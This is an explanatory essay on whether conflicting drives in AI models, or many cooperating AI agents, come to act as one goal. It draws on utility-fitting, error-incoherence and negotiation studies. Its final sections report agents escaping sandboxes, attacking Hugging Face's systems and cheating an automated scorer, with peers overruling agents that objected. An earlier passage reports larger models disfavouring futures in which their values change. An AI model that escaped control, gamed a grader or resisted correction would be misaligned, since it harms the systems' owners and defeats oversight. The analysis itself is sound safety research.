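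The two divisions illustrate why people might accept this cost. Suppose the company adopts a charter that guarantees each division 30 a year, whoever wins control. A fight then affects only the other 40 in each budget. Fighting at once is worth 120 + 0.4 × 160 − 10 = 174 to B, and fighting a year later is worth 90 + 0.1 × 120 − 10 = 92. A can therefore keep the peace by letting B have 82 of the first budget. Without the charter, A could not have bought peace out of that budget. A benefits too, since it expects 226 from peace and 206 from a fight. Because the charter narrows the gap between winning and losing, the divisions can stay at peace without sharing a goal. However, somebody, such as a court or an independent board, must enforce the guarantee against the winner.

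Limits on power can also help those who hold it, for example by making it easier for them to borrow. In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the English Crown had struggled to borrow because a king could refuse to repay. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more control over the Crown's finances, lenders had more reason to expect repayment, and government debt grew from roughly £1 million to nearly £17 million within a decade. A major war also increased the need for loans, so the new constitution was not the only cause.

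Divided power remains expensive. The United States government partly shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025 because a funding bill could not get the 60 votes that Senate rules required. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost the economy about $11 billion. President Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the 60-vote rule, which would have let their party pass the bill alone. Their leaders refused, and several senators said they would want the rule's protection when the Democrats next had a majority.

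## Whether conflicting drives in one AI model become one goal

Spouses, department heads and senators can explain what they want and refuse to cooperate until they get some of it, but it is much less clear whether anything inside an AI model can. A large language model (LLM) is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust the parameters further so that it gives more answers that people or scoring programs rate highly. The model acquires drives through this training, without developers writing goals into it directly. These drives are learned tendencies to favour some results over others in certain situations, and they can conflict.

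For example, a model that writes software may have learned both to add safety checks and to keep programs short. If it keeps adding a check and deleting it again, it wastes effort, much as the two Alices do with their switch. Training might change the drives until they no longer obstruct each other, or the model might detect the conflict and change itself.

### What training does to a conflict

Suppose a program scores 80 points with the check and 60 without it, and the model loses 5 points for work it later deletes. Keeping the check scores 80, never adding it scores 60, and adding it and then deleting it scores 55. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, will push the model toward keeping the check. The training algorithm makes this change, so neither drive needs to foresee the waste or agree to anything.

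Two drives can both remain after their conflict ends, each guiding the model in different situations. If a check raises the score of a large program but lowers that of a short script from 70 to 60, training will favour checks in large programs and brevity in scripts. Training also puts no direct pressure on the model to remove a conflict that doesn't lower its score, or one that arises only in situations that training didn't include.

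The assumptions behind the original argument therefore apply differently to the two routes:

| Assumption | Training removes the conflict | The model changes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Something detects the waste | The score falls, provided the conflict affects it | The model has to recognise the conflict in its own behaviour |
| Something can change the collective | The training algorithm adjusts the parameters | The model needs access to its parameters, its standing instructions or the training of its successor |
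| The settlement lasts | It lasts until more training or an unfamiliar situation disturbs it | The drive that lost must be unable to undo the change |
| Preferences are stable | The scoring must be stable, but the drives need not be | The drives must favour roughly the same change each time the model considers it |

A drive on its own probably can't foresee, negotiate or commit. It resembles the habit of picking up a phone, which rewards can change but promises can't. The model as a whole can predict consequences and write out the case for each side of a dilemma before it answers. But its parameters normally stay the same during a conversation, so a compromise it reaches in writing can guide it only while it still has that text. The next conversation starts with the same drives as before. A lasting commitment needs something that survives the conversation, such as a file of instructions the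 model writes to itself or a developer who trains the model on its own compromises.

Greater capability may make conflict more likely. In *Representation and Agency*, Nicholas Shea argues that as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex, its actions are more likely to undermine one another. For example, someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends may get little of either if the relative importance of the two changes from minute to minute. Shea concludes that engineers will have to give AI agents some means of staying consistent, by design or through training, so on this view the pressure toward unity acts mainly on the engineers.

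### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

If training unifies a model's drives, a single utility function should describe the choices of better-trained models more accurately. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 openly available and 5 proprietary LLMs. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly gave each model two of these outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

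They allowed for some randomness by treating the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The more accurately one set of means and variances predicts all the choices, the more coherent they are.

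The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences among three random outcomes formed a circle, like the apple, the pear and the quince, less than 1% of the time. Random answers would form a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

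Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences reversed. This fits the last step of the argument, in which whatever is in charge prefers to stay in charge. However, the models only compared descriptions of such futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

Their results on patience fit the argument less well. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its answers followed the same kind of curve that Ainslie uses for addicts. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. A model that applied it afresh each month would abandon its plans as the smoker does. Mazeika and colleagues only asked about delays from one starting point, so it is unclear whether the models would reverse their choices as time passed.

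Pooling answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answered "A" would therefore choose each outcome half the time, and the fit would represent it as indifferent even though it had contradicted itself. Pooling is a sensible way to remove a bias toward the first option, but it hides the effect of order on the model's choices.

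*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites several findings that LLM judgments shift with the order of the options, the method of asking and superficial wording. It also found that several hidden rankings predict one model's choices better than a single ranking does. Suppose a model ranks apple above pear above quince in 60% of its answers and uses the reverse ranking in the rest. Apple beats pear, pear beats quince and apple beats quince, each 60% of the time, so the majority choices fit a single ranking. But if one utility function with equal noise for each fruit had produced the first two figures, apple would beat quince about 69% of the time. The gap between 60% and 69% shows that more than one ranking produced the choices. The rankings might come from separate drives, or merely from two ways of reading the question.

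Asking for amounts of money gives a stricter test. A model that estimates somebody would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair should also estimate that this person would pay $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such estimates. However, the models were judging another person's preferences, so this is stronger evidence about their reliability as advisers than about their own drives.

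Even if a model's answers are consistent, they might have little to do with what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered LLMs outcomes with high fitted utility in return for better work. They concluded that coherent choices between pairs of outcomes are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Some models won't state a clear preference at all. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that LLMs state with their choices in detailed scenarios, but had to exclude Claude because it was too neutral.

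A spouse's bargaining weight affects what the couple buys, but a utility function fitted to an LLM's answers may affect only its answers to similar questions. The trend in *Utility Engineering* is therefore good evidence that larger models answer such questions more consistently, but much weaker evidence that their drives have merged into one goal.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If a model did have one wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

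error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
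| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 9 or 13, equally often | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The last row has less bias and less variance than the third, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias is so much smaller. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" in this sense while its answers become more accurate and more alike.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers.

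On all these tasks, models made more inconsistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median still had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

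Averaging several attempts reduces the inconsistency. In the last row of the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging had the expected effect with o4-mini, but once a model has deleted a customer's files, it can't average that action with other attempts. A larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

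Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They reason that very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to optimising one thing, so developers must work hard to produce an optimiser. However, they add that if developers reward the wrong thing, capable models may pursue it consistently, and that error could come to dominate.

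Critics objected to basing this forecast on the measurements. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls the technical definition of incoherence uninteresting and says the researchers' public statements confuse it with the ordinary meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models tested would also fit the results.

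In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers accepted much of the complaint about language, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and promised a revision. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other.

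A more basic problem is that the measure can penalise a settlement between conflicting drives and miss a continuing conflict. Suppose the two Alices toss a fair coin and leave the switch wherever it lands. If we count "on" as correct and repeat this many times, half of the error comes from variance, although nobody wastes any effort after the toss. If they instead kept struggling in exactly the same way every time, the error-incoherence would be 0.

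The results still make it harder to argue that capability alone makes a model steadily pursue one goal. However, Hägele and colleagues studied a limited set of models, in the summer of 2025.

### Drives as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) describe each component by the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes, and treat the logarithm of each probability as the component's utility for that outcome. A component therefore favours the outcomes to which it gives higher probabilities.

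Suppose two drives in an assistant can lead to a clear answer, a rambling one or a curt one. Both drives strongly favour clarity but differ about the other two:

| | Clear | Rambling | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drive | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Second drive | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

To calculate the logarithmic pool, we raise each drive's probability for an outcome to the power of that drive's weight, multiply the results and rescale them so that they add up to 1. With weights of one half, the rambling answer gets √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04, the curt answer gets the same and the clear one gets 0.9. These add up to 0.98, so we divide each by 0.98. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, as with the two owners of the machine. But the pool gives every outcome some probability, while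 the owners' machine always chooses the plan with the highest sum.

Acting alone, the first drive has an expected utility of about −0.375. The pool raises this to −0.360 because it makes the clear answer more likely and the rambling one less likely, which outweighs the increase in curt answers. The second drive gains the same amount. The simple average would lower both to −0.417. It is equivalent to choosing one drive at random and letting it determine the answer, which exposes each drive to the other's worst choices.

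Lee and colleagues prove that, with utilities defined this way, simple averaging can never make one component better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can make every component better off if there are at least three possible outcomes, but not if there are two distinct drives and only two outcomes. For example, if one drive gives a clear answer a probability of 80% and the other gives it 60%, the pooled probability is about 71%, which makes the second drive better off and the first worse off. If the drives favoured opposite answers, both would be worse off.

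So a merger can benefit every component without any of them compensating another. But Lee and colleagues prove this about probability distributions and do not measure drives inside an existing network. Components gain only when their preferences fit together in the right way, and the theorems don't guarantee that training produces such preferences. The drives also don't bargain over their weights, which are part of the set-up.

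Lee and colleagues also prove that any given set of probabilities can result from pooling two or more different components, however many there are. Finding three hypothetical drives that reproduce a model's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model contains them, since a different number of drives would reproduce it just as well.

The framework also suggests that one drive may not completely defeat another. It models the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a friendly character called Luigi also creates a hostile counterpart. Lee and colleagues prove that, for small changes, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than encouraging the friendly one alone. This resembles the human cases in which an overruled part keeps resisting, but this result is also a theorem about an idealised model.

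### Whether a model would remake itself

In an early experiment, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tested whether models would choose to remove inconsistencies in their own preferences. They showed two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, sets of six cards from the strategy game Dominion and asked which card in each pair they preferred. GPT-4's choices contained fewer circles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example) than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers pointed out a circle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

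This only weakly supports the idea that a model would unify its goals. The researchers found the circles for GPT-4, which could say that it wanted to change but had no way to do so. The cards are also useful only for winning the game, so a circle is a mistake about how to win. Correcting a mistake is much easier than removing a conflict between drives when one must give up something pursued for its own sake.

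nostalgebraist, whose question started the 2022 discussion about fixed goals, doubts that a sensible model would turn itself into a powerful optimiser. Strong optimisers tend to overshoot their targets. Suppose each round of editing adds 10 points of polish to a text, but the meaning lost is worth 1 point after one round, 4 after two, 9 after three and so on. The text is at its best after five rounds, when it has gained 50 points and lost 25. An optimiser that sees only the polish will keep going, and after ten rounds the whole gain has disappeared.

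For this reason, nostalgebraist argues, sensible designs include checks on optimisation. An engineer may let a program search for the lightest bridge but will then test the result and reject it if it looks wrong. A capable mind could use optimisation in the same way, as a tool inside a larger process that has no single target.

The checks also need a standard for weighing lightness against safety. If they apply the same standard every time, the whole process may still maximise one function, though a more complicated one than the search program uses. If they don't, they may reject one bridge and later accept another that is both heavier and less safe. But the engineer may be unable to write the full standard down, and in that case replacing the checks with a single formula would be dangerous.

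nostalgebraist also thinks that a model unsure of its values would hesitate to remake itself. Suppose that adopting a goal permanently is worth 10 if the goal is right and −20 if it is wrong, while waiting is worth 3. The model should commit only if it is more than about 77% sure of the goal. This is a good reason for delay, but it depends on waiting being cheap. If delay became harmful and were worth −2, the threshold would fall to 60%.

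*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that no animal or sophisticated AI acts as if it had one permanent goal. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, replied that an agent can leave itself unchanged and still build a strong optimiser. Humans, for example, are already building AI systems unlike themselves. To rule out such optimisers, Nesov says, one would have to show that they are impossible even when somebody tries to make one. He thinks one could always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, although this would be inefficient at first and a bad idea for most goals.

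The post's writer replied that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly. Developers can only search for one through processes like training, which the writer doesn't expect to produce utility maximisers. Nesov expects the ability to design minds directly to come with time, perhaps from AI systems that are only weakly coherent. He thinks strong optimisation is the likely end state, but he doesn't insist that it will be utility maximisation.

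If Nesov is right, a single goal could take over without the drives of any existing model merging. But a model with conflicting drives would still have to choose which goal to give its successor. Its drives would be in the same position as the two owners, who both gain from sharing a machine but disagree about how to program it.

### Drives that stay out of each other's way

Other participants in that discussion expect something between constant conflict and a single goal. They think an agent's drives gradually stop obstructing one another, and the agent resolves the inconsistencies it notices and cares about. But they don't think it becomes a maximiser in every situation, because that would mean changing itself in ways its present drives oppose. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks a supporter of the single-goal view whether they would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function.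 Most people would presumably refuse, since the function would leave out much of what they care about.

The post quotes the AI researcher Alex Turner, who describes utility as a measuring stick. An agent with one drive for dogs and another for diamonds can use it to avoid wasting resources that could get it more of either. But the agent needn't use the same measure everywhere.

Suppose an agent has one drive for diamonds and another for dogs, and will give up as many as three diamonds for a dog at home but only one when it travels. It buys a dog at home for three diamonds and refuses one abroad for two. If it had refused the dog at home and bought the one abroad, it would have the same number of dogs and one more diamond. If both drives are for totals, the agent has therefore wasted a diamond. But if the dog drive is only for dogs at home, the other choice would have satisfied that drive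 less, so the agent has wasted nothing. How far the drives merge therefore depends on whether they extend to outcomes beyond the situations that activate them. Training on long projects may encourage drives that do, because early decisions then affect the score for work done much later.

Another participant in the discussion expected reinforcement learning to narrow a model's goals, but not necessarily to stop its drives from conflicting. This participant noted that prediction gives a model a target at every word, while reinforcement learning may reward only a few results.

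Kaj Sotala, who describes human minds as collections of subagents, expects very capable AI systems to keep specialised parts too. Designing a machine takes different knowledge from persuading a person, and only so much information can reach one place at once. Developers could remove outright contradictions between the parts, but the system would still have to decide how much control each part gets in each situation.

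Setting priorities among an AI's parts is itself a source of conflict. Sotala imagines a part that works on nanotechnology and keeps studying minor details long after they stop being useful. The other parts can stop it only if they can change the priorities, but then each has a reason to rig them in its own favour. He therefore thinks the first superintelligent AI may be too divided to achieve anything as complex as taking over the world. But he expects AI systems to become much better integrated than people, and one such system might succeed after enough attempts by different developers.

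In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that strange and tangled drives would be dangerous in an AI that optimised the long-term future as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous actions. Such systems don't need drives that resemble human ones or fit together neatly. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes that no human would make.

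How a model's drives merge could matter a great deal for safety. Suppose its aversion to deceiving people becomes one term in a weighted sum and subtracts 50 from any option that involves deception. The model will then deceive somebody if it expects to gain 60. If the aversion instead rules out deception before the model compares its remaining options, no gain will lead it to deceive. A model with less unified drives could therefore be safer. Carlsmith recognises that such a model might still find a harmful plan that its aversions don't cover, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on drives like these in AI systems smarter than humans.

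These views lead to different predictions about more capable models:

| View | What to expect as models improve |
|---|---|
| The drives merge or one of them wins | The same trade-off between drives explains choices in every kind of task, and the model tries to preserve it |
| The drives learn to avoid one another | The model stops undoing its own work, but its trade-offs still change with the task |
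| nostalgebraist | The model keeps optimisation inside checks and avoids permanent changes to its values |
| Hägele and colleagues | On long and difficult tasks, repeated attempts go wrong in different ways |
| Sotala | Specialised parts remain, but the system gets better at deciding which one should be in control |
| Carlsmith | Strange drives can still add up to safe behaviour in the situations the model actually meets |

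Two-way choices between unrelated outcomes can't easily distinguish the first two rows. A better test would be to find two drives that affect a model's work, measure how the model trades one against the other in several kinds of task, and then let the model rewrite its own standing instructions. If the drives were merging, the trade-offs should become more alike across tasks after the rewriting and stay that way when the model later had a chance to change them back.

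## Whether many AI agents working together act as one

A developer can run many AI agents at once, each a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser. Agents with conflicting aims can waste effort in the same ways as people, but they can also settle their conflicts in some ways that people can't. An agent can run as multiple copies, let another agent read its instructions, or help build a replacement for both of them.

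Agents can act as one to different degrees. Suppose two shops each have an agent that buys stock, and the agents combine their orders to get a discount. They share a plan, which lasts until one of them finds a cheaper supplier. If each also wanted to lower the other shop's costs, they would share a goal, and whichever found the cheaper supplier would tell the other. They would have a lasting shared utility function only if they kept making the same trade-offs, such as cost against delivery time, in every later order. According to the argument about conflicting components, a collective moves toward this last and strongest kind of unity.

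Many groups of agents can't be used to test that prediction, because their designers gave them a single objective. Agents that play the manager, architect and developer of one software project, for example, may interfere with each other's work, but they have no opposed aims to reconcile. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such cooperative groups from competitive ones and from mixed-motive groups, whose members' interests only partly agree. It describes most realistic settings as mixed.

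### Copies, readable code and mergers

Suppose two agents schedule work on a shared computing cluster, one for a hospital and one for a bank. If both follow an agreed timetable, each gets a payoff of 6. If both ignore it, each gets 4. If only one ignores it, that agent gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each agent gains 2 by ignoring the timetable, whatever the other does, so without a commitment both ignore it and get 4.

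If the agents are copies of one model, each may expect the other to choose as it does. Let *p* be the chance that they choose alike. Complying is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and ignoring the timetable is worth 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*), so complying is better when *p* is above 0.75. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. In practice, the two may also choose differently, because the bank's copy has the same parameters as the hospital's but is instructed to serve the bank.

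Readable code gives a firmer basis for trust. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each side submits a program that can read the other side's program. If both owners submit a program that follows the timetable when the other program is an exact copy of itself and ignores the timetable otherwise, each owner gets 6. An owner who submits anything else gets at most 4, so neither has a reason to switch.

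A single extra space would break this arrangement, since the programs would no longer match. In 2014 a group that included Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced comparing texts with searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate. That works for short programs written in a suitable logic, but nobody can prove such things about an LLM with billions of parameters. Two agents could check that their parameters match, but they would also need to see each other's instructions and everything each had read since.

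An enforceable agreement requires each agent to know less about the other. If each owner deposits more than 2 with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the timetable, complying is the better choice whatever the other side does. The third party must be able to detect a breach, which is easy for a timetable but much harder for a promise such as "use the cluster only for urgent work".

The agents could also merge by handing the cluster to a successor that maximises a weighted sum of the two owners' utilities. Richard Ngo objects that neither agent could read the other's goals. Even if they solved that problem, the merger would bind the agents but not their owners. If the hospital later needed the cluster all day, it could switch the successor off, unless it had also given up the power to do so. The compromise would last if neither owner could switch the successor off, but most owners would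 have good reason to refuse that arrangement.

### Private information and opposed owners

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which deals with power grids, lists the usual causes of conflict between agents: misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, divided authority and poor timing. It also notes that many older methods rely on a coordinator who knows the state of the whole system and every agent's aims. Agents that work for different companies may not want to reveal that much. If a hospital's agent and a bank's agent share a cluster, the hospital's agent gets more of it by making routine work look urgent, and the bank's agent knows this.

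More openness might not be enough, because LLM agents can miss efficient deals even when they know each other's preferences. In bargaining experiments, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could usually state what the other side wanted but rarely used this to get something in return. Their opening offers and their habit of accommodating the latest request influenced the outcome more. For example, if a seller cares most about price and a buyer about early delivery, a good negotiator for the buyer would offer a higher price on condition that the goods came sooner. An agent that simply raises its offer gains nothing from understanding what the seller wants.

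Owners can also make their agents bargain harder than they would themselves. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, which is worth less to them with each round of delay. If each side values a deal one round later at 90% of a deal now, the side that proposes first gets about 53%. If that side instead uses an agent that acts as though the later deal were worth 95%, and the other side believes this, its share rises to 69%. If both sides do this, the first proposer's share drops to about 51%.

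*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points to this choice in its experiments on supply chains. An owner's cost of delay is fixed, but the owner can choose how patient the agent will be. Each owner therefore has a reason to deploy an agent whose preferences differ from their own, and a compromise between two such agents may not be fair to their owners.

### Larger gains and larger shares for the stronger

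Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that greater ability helps agents find better compromises but also helps one of them dominate. Their study, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, covered more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. In the three types of game, agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided how to spend a common budget. The researchers varied how strongly the agents competed. They measured ability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and by how much reasoning the model could do before it acted.

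Higher-rated agents made the joint result more efficient and took more from weaker counterparts. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Extra reasoning did not reliably produce better bargains.

Suppose two weak agents reach a deal worth 60 and take 30 each, and each would get 10 without a deal. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and raises the deal's value to 80. If the stronger agent takes 45, the weaker one gets 35, and both sides are better off than before. If the stronger agent takes 55, the weaker one gets 25, which is less than it got with an equally weak partner. The weaker agent still has reason to accept, because it would get only 10 without a deal.

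The results therefore support only part of the argument for a single goal. Stronger agents waste less of what is available, as the argument predicts, but the goal behind the joint plan may give the weaker side very little weight. At the extreme, the stronger agent takes 70 and leaves 10, which the weaker side accepts voluntarily even though it is hardly better than no deal. Unlike a side that has lost control, the weaker side can still walk away, but this would protect it less if the stronger agent could also reduce what it would get without a deal.

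The inequality can end if the owner of the weaker agent buys a better one, but an owner who can't afford one will remain at a disadvantage. The effect of unequal ability also depends on the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when agents differed in ability.

Capability may not be the main influence on who gets what. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, more capable models created more value, but the division of that value depended heavily on which companies' models faced each other, sometimes more than on capability. A model's results against a copy of itself also did not carry over directly to negotiations with another company's model. If a model's bargaining weight depends on its opponent, replacing one agent can change the group's trade-offs, much as one partner's new job can change a couple's.

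Agents with opposed goals can also cooperate without settling their conflict. In the game in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), players fight for territory on a map, see only the areas they control or border, and negotiate as they play. People did about as well as the best LLM agents. Flexible coordination was important, and changing how the agents negotiated improved their performance. Two players might both gain by restraining a third and then turn on each other, so negotiating better may mean knowing when to drop a shared plan.

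### Training two copies to agree

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tried to teach a model to settle conflicts. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B, an openly available LLM, opposed personas. One persona might prioritize cutting costs, for example, and the other the highest quality. The training set had 25 pairs of personas and 1,100 dilemmas, and the copies had up to seven rounds to agree on what to do. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had agreed and scored the result from 0 to 5, with 0 if they had not.

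The training algorithm compared eight dialogues about each dilemma. If seven scored 4 and one scored 0, the average would be 3.5, and training would make the moves in the failed dialogue much less likely and the moves in the others slightly more likely. Only one of the two copies learned from each dialogue.

On test dilemmas, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. Judging the quality of the resolutions, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original in 57% of its consistent verdicts when the model always produced its most likely next word, and in 63% when words were sampled with some randomness. The 57% figure varied by about ten points between runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

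Agreeing faster did not mean reaching better resolutions. A third version of the model, trained on the same scoring standard but without negotiating, also settled in fewer rounds than the original, yet the judge preferred its resolutions only about 40% of the time. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that fast convergence may mean premature compromise.

In one dilemma, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime that someone else is in prison for. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which satisfies both aims if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

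The larger difficulty is that the score measured "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how well either persona did. A copy could abandon the quality it was supposed to defend without lowering its score, provided the judge liked the result. The training thus gave both copies a shared goal in advance and treated their opposed aims as roles. Testing whether conflict itself leads to compromise would require rewarding each copy for its own persona's success and then seeing what the two agreed on.

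### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how these agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

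The agents had little reason to conflict. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same internal model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that seemed impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents wanted a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. A method that worked for one could work for the others, and one agent passing didn't stop another from passing.

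The agents divided the work without anyone appointing a manager. One agent that was running low on computing time handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and far more time left. The newer agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents split their assignments and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

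Agents disagreed mostly about shared files and timing. They managed these disagreements by naming an owner for a file, asking others to hold off, or announcing a plan and waiting for vetoes. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not reply. Another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded a backup, which the owner accepted on returning. These methods did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that some agents had ignored requests to pause while their messages blocked another group's work. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

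Sharing the same parameters did not solve the problem of trust among the agents either. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that identified the attack as malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that left because they considered it unethical. Another asked the board whether it could email a private dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. But such objections seldom restrained the group. One agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another gave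 it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and it continued. This ended the disagreement without a compromise, because the first agent's doubts had no influence on the result.

### What agents gave up for one another

The best evidence of a shared goal comes from agents that risked their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Some tried experiments that could crash their own environment. One agent promised to run such a test, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and it apparently did. Like the owner who loses the coin toss, this agent had to keep its promise when the others could no longer offer it much in return.

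These sacrifices are stronger evidence that a volunteer values other agents' success when it has more to lose. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, which adds three expected passes. A volunteer with a 5% chance of passing its own task gives up 0.05 expected passes, so it will agree if it values another agent's pass at least a sixtieth as much as its own. If its chance were 60%, it would have to value another agent's pass at least a fifth as much as its own.

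Many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already got their answer by cheating. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own utility might already be near zero. Another agent, which had invented one type of experiment, cancelled its own version because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit. These agents gave some weight to one another, but the cases don't show that they all maximised the group's success.

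Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or accessing it, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. An AI model assigned these labels, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although agents running that model had taken part in the incident. If the labels are roughly right, most agents had their own reasons to follow the shared plan.

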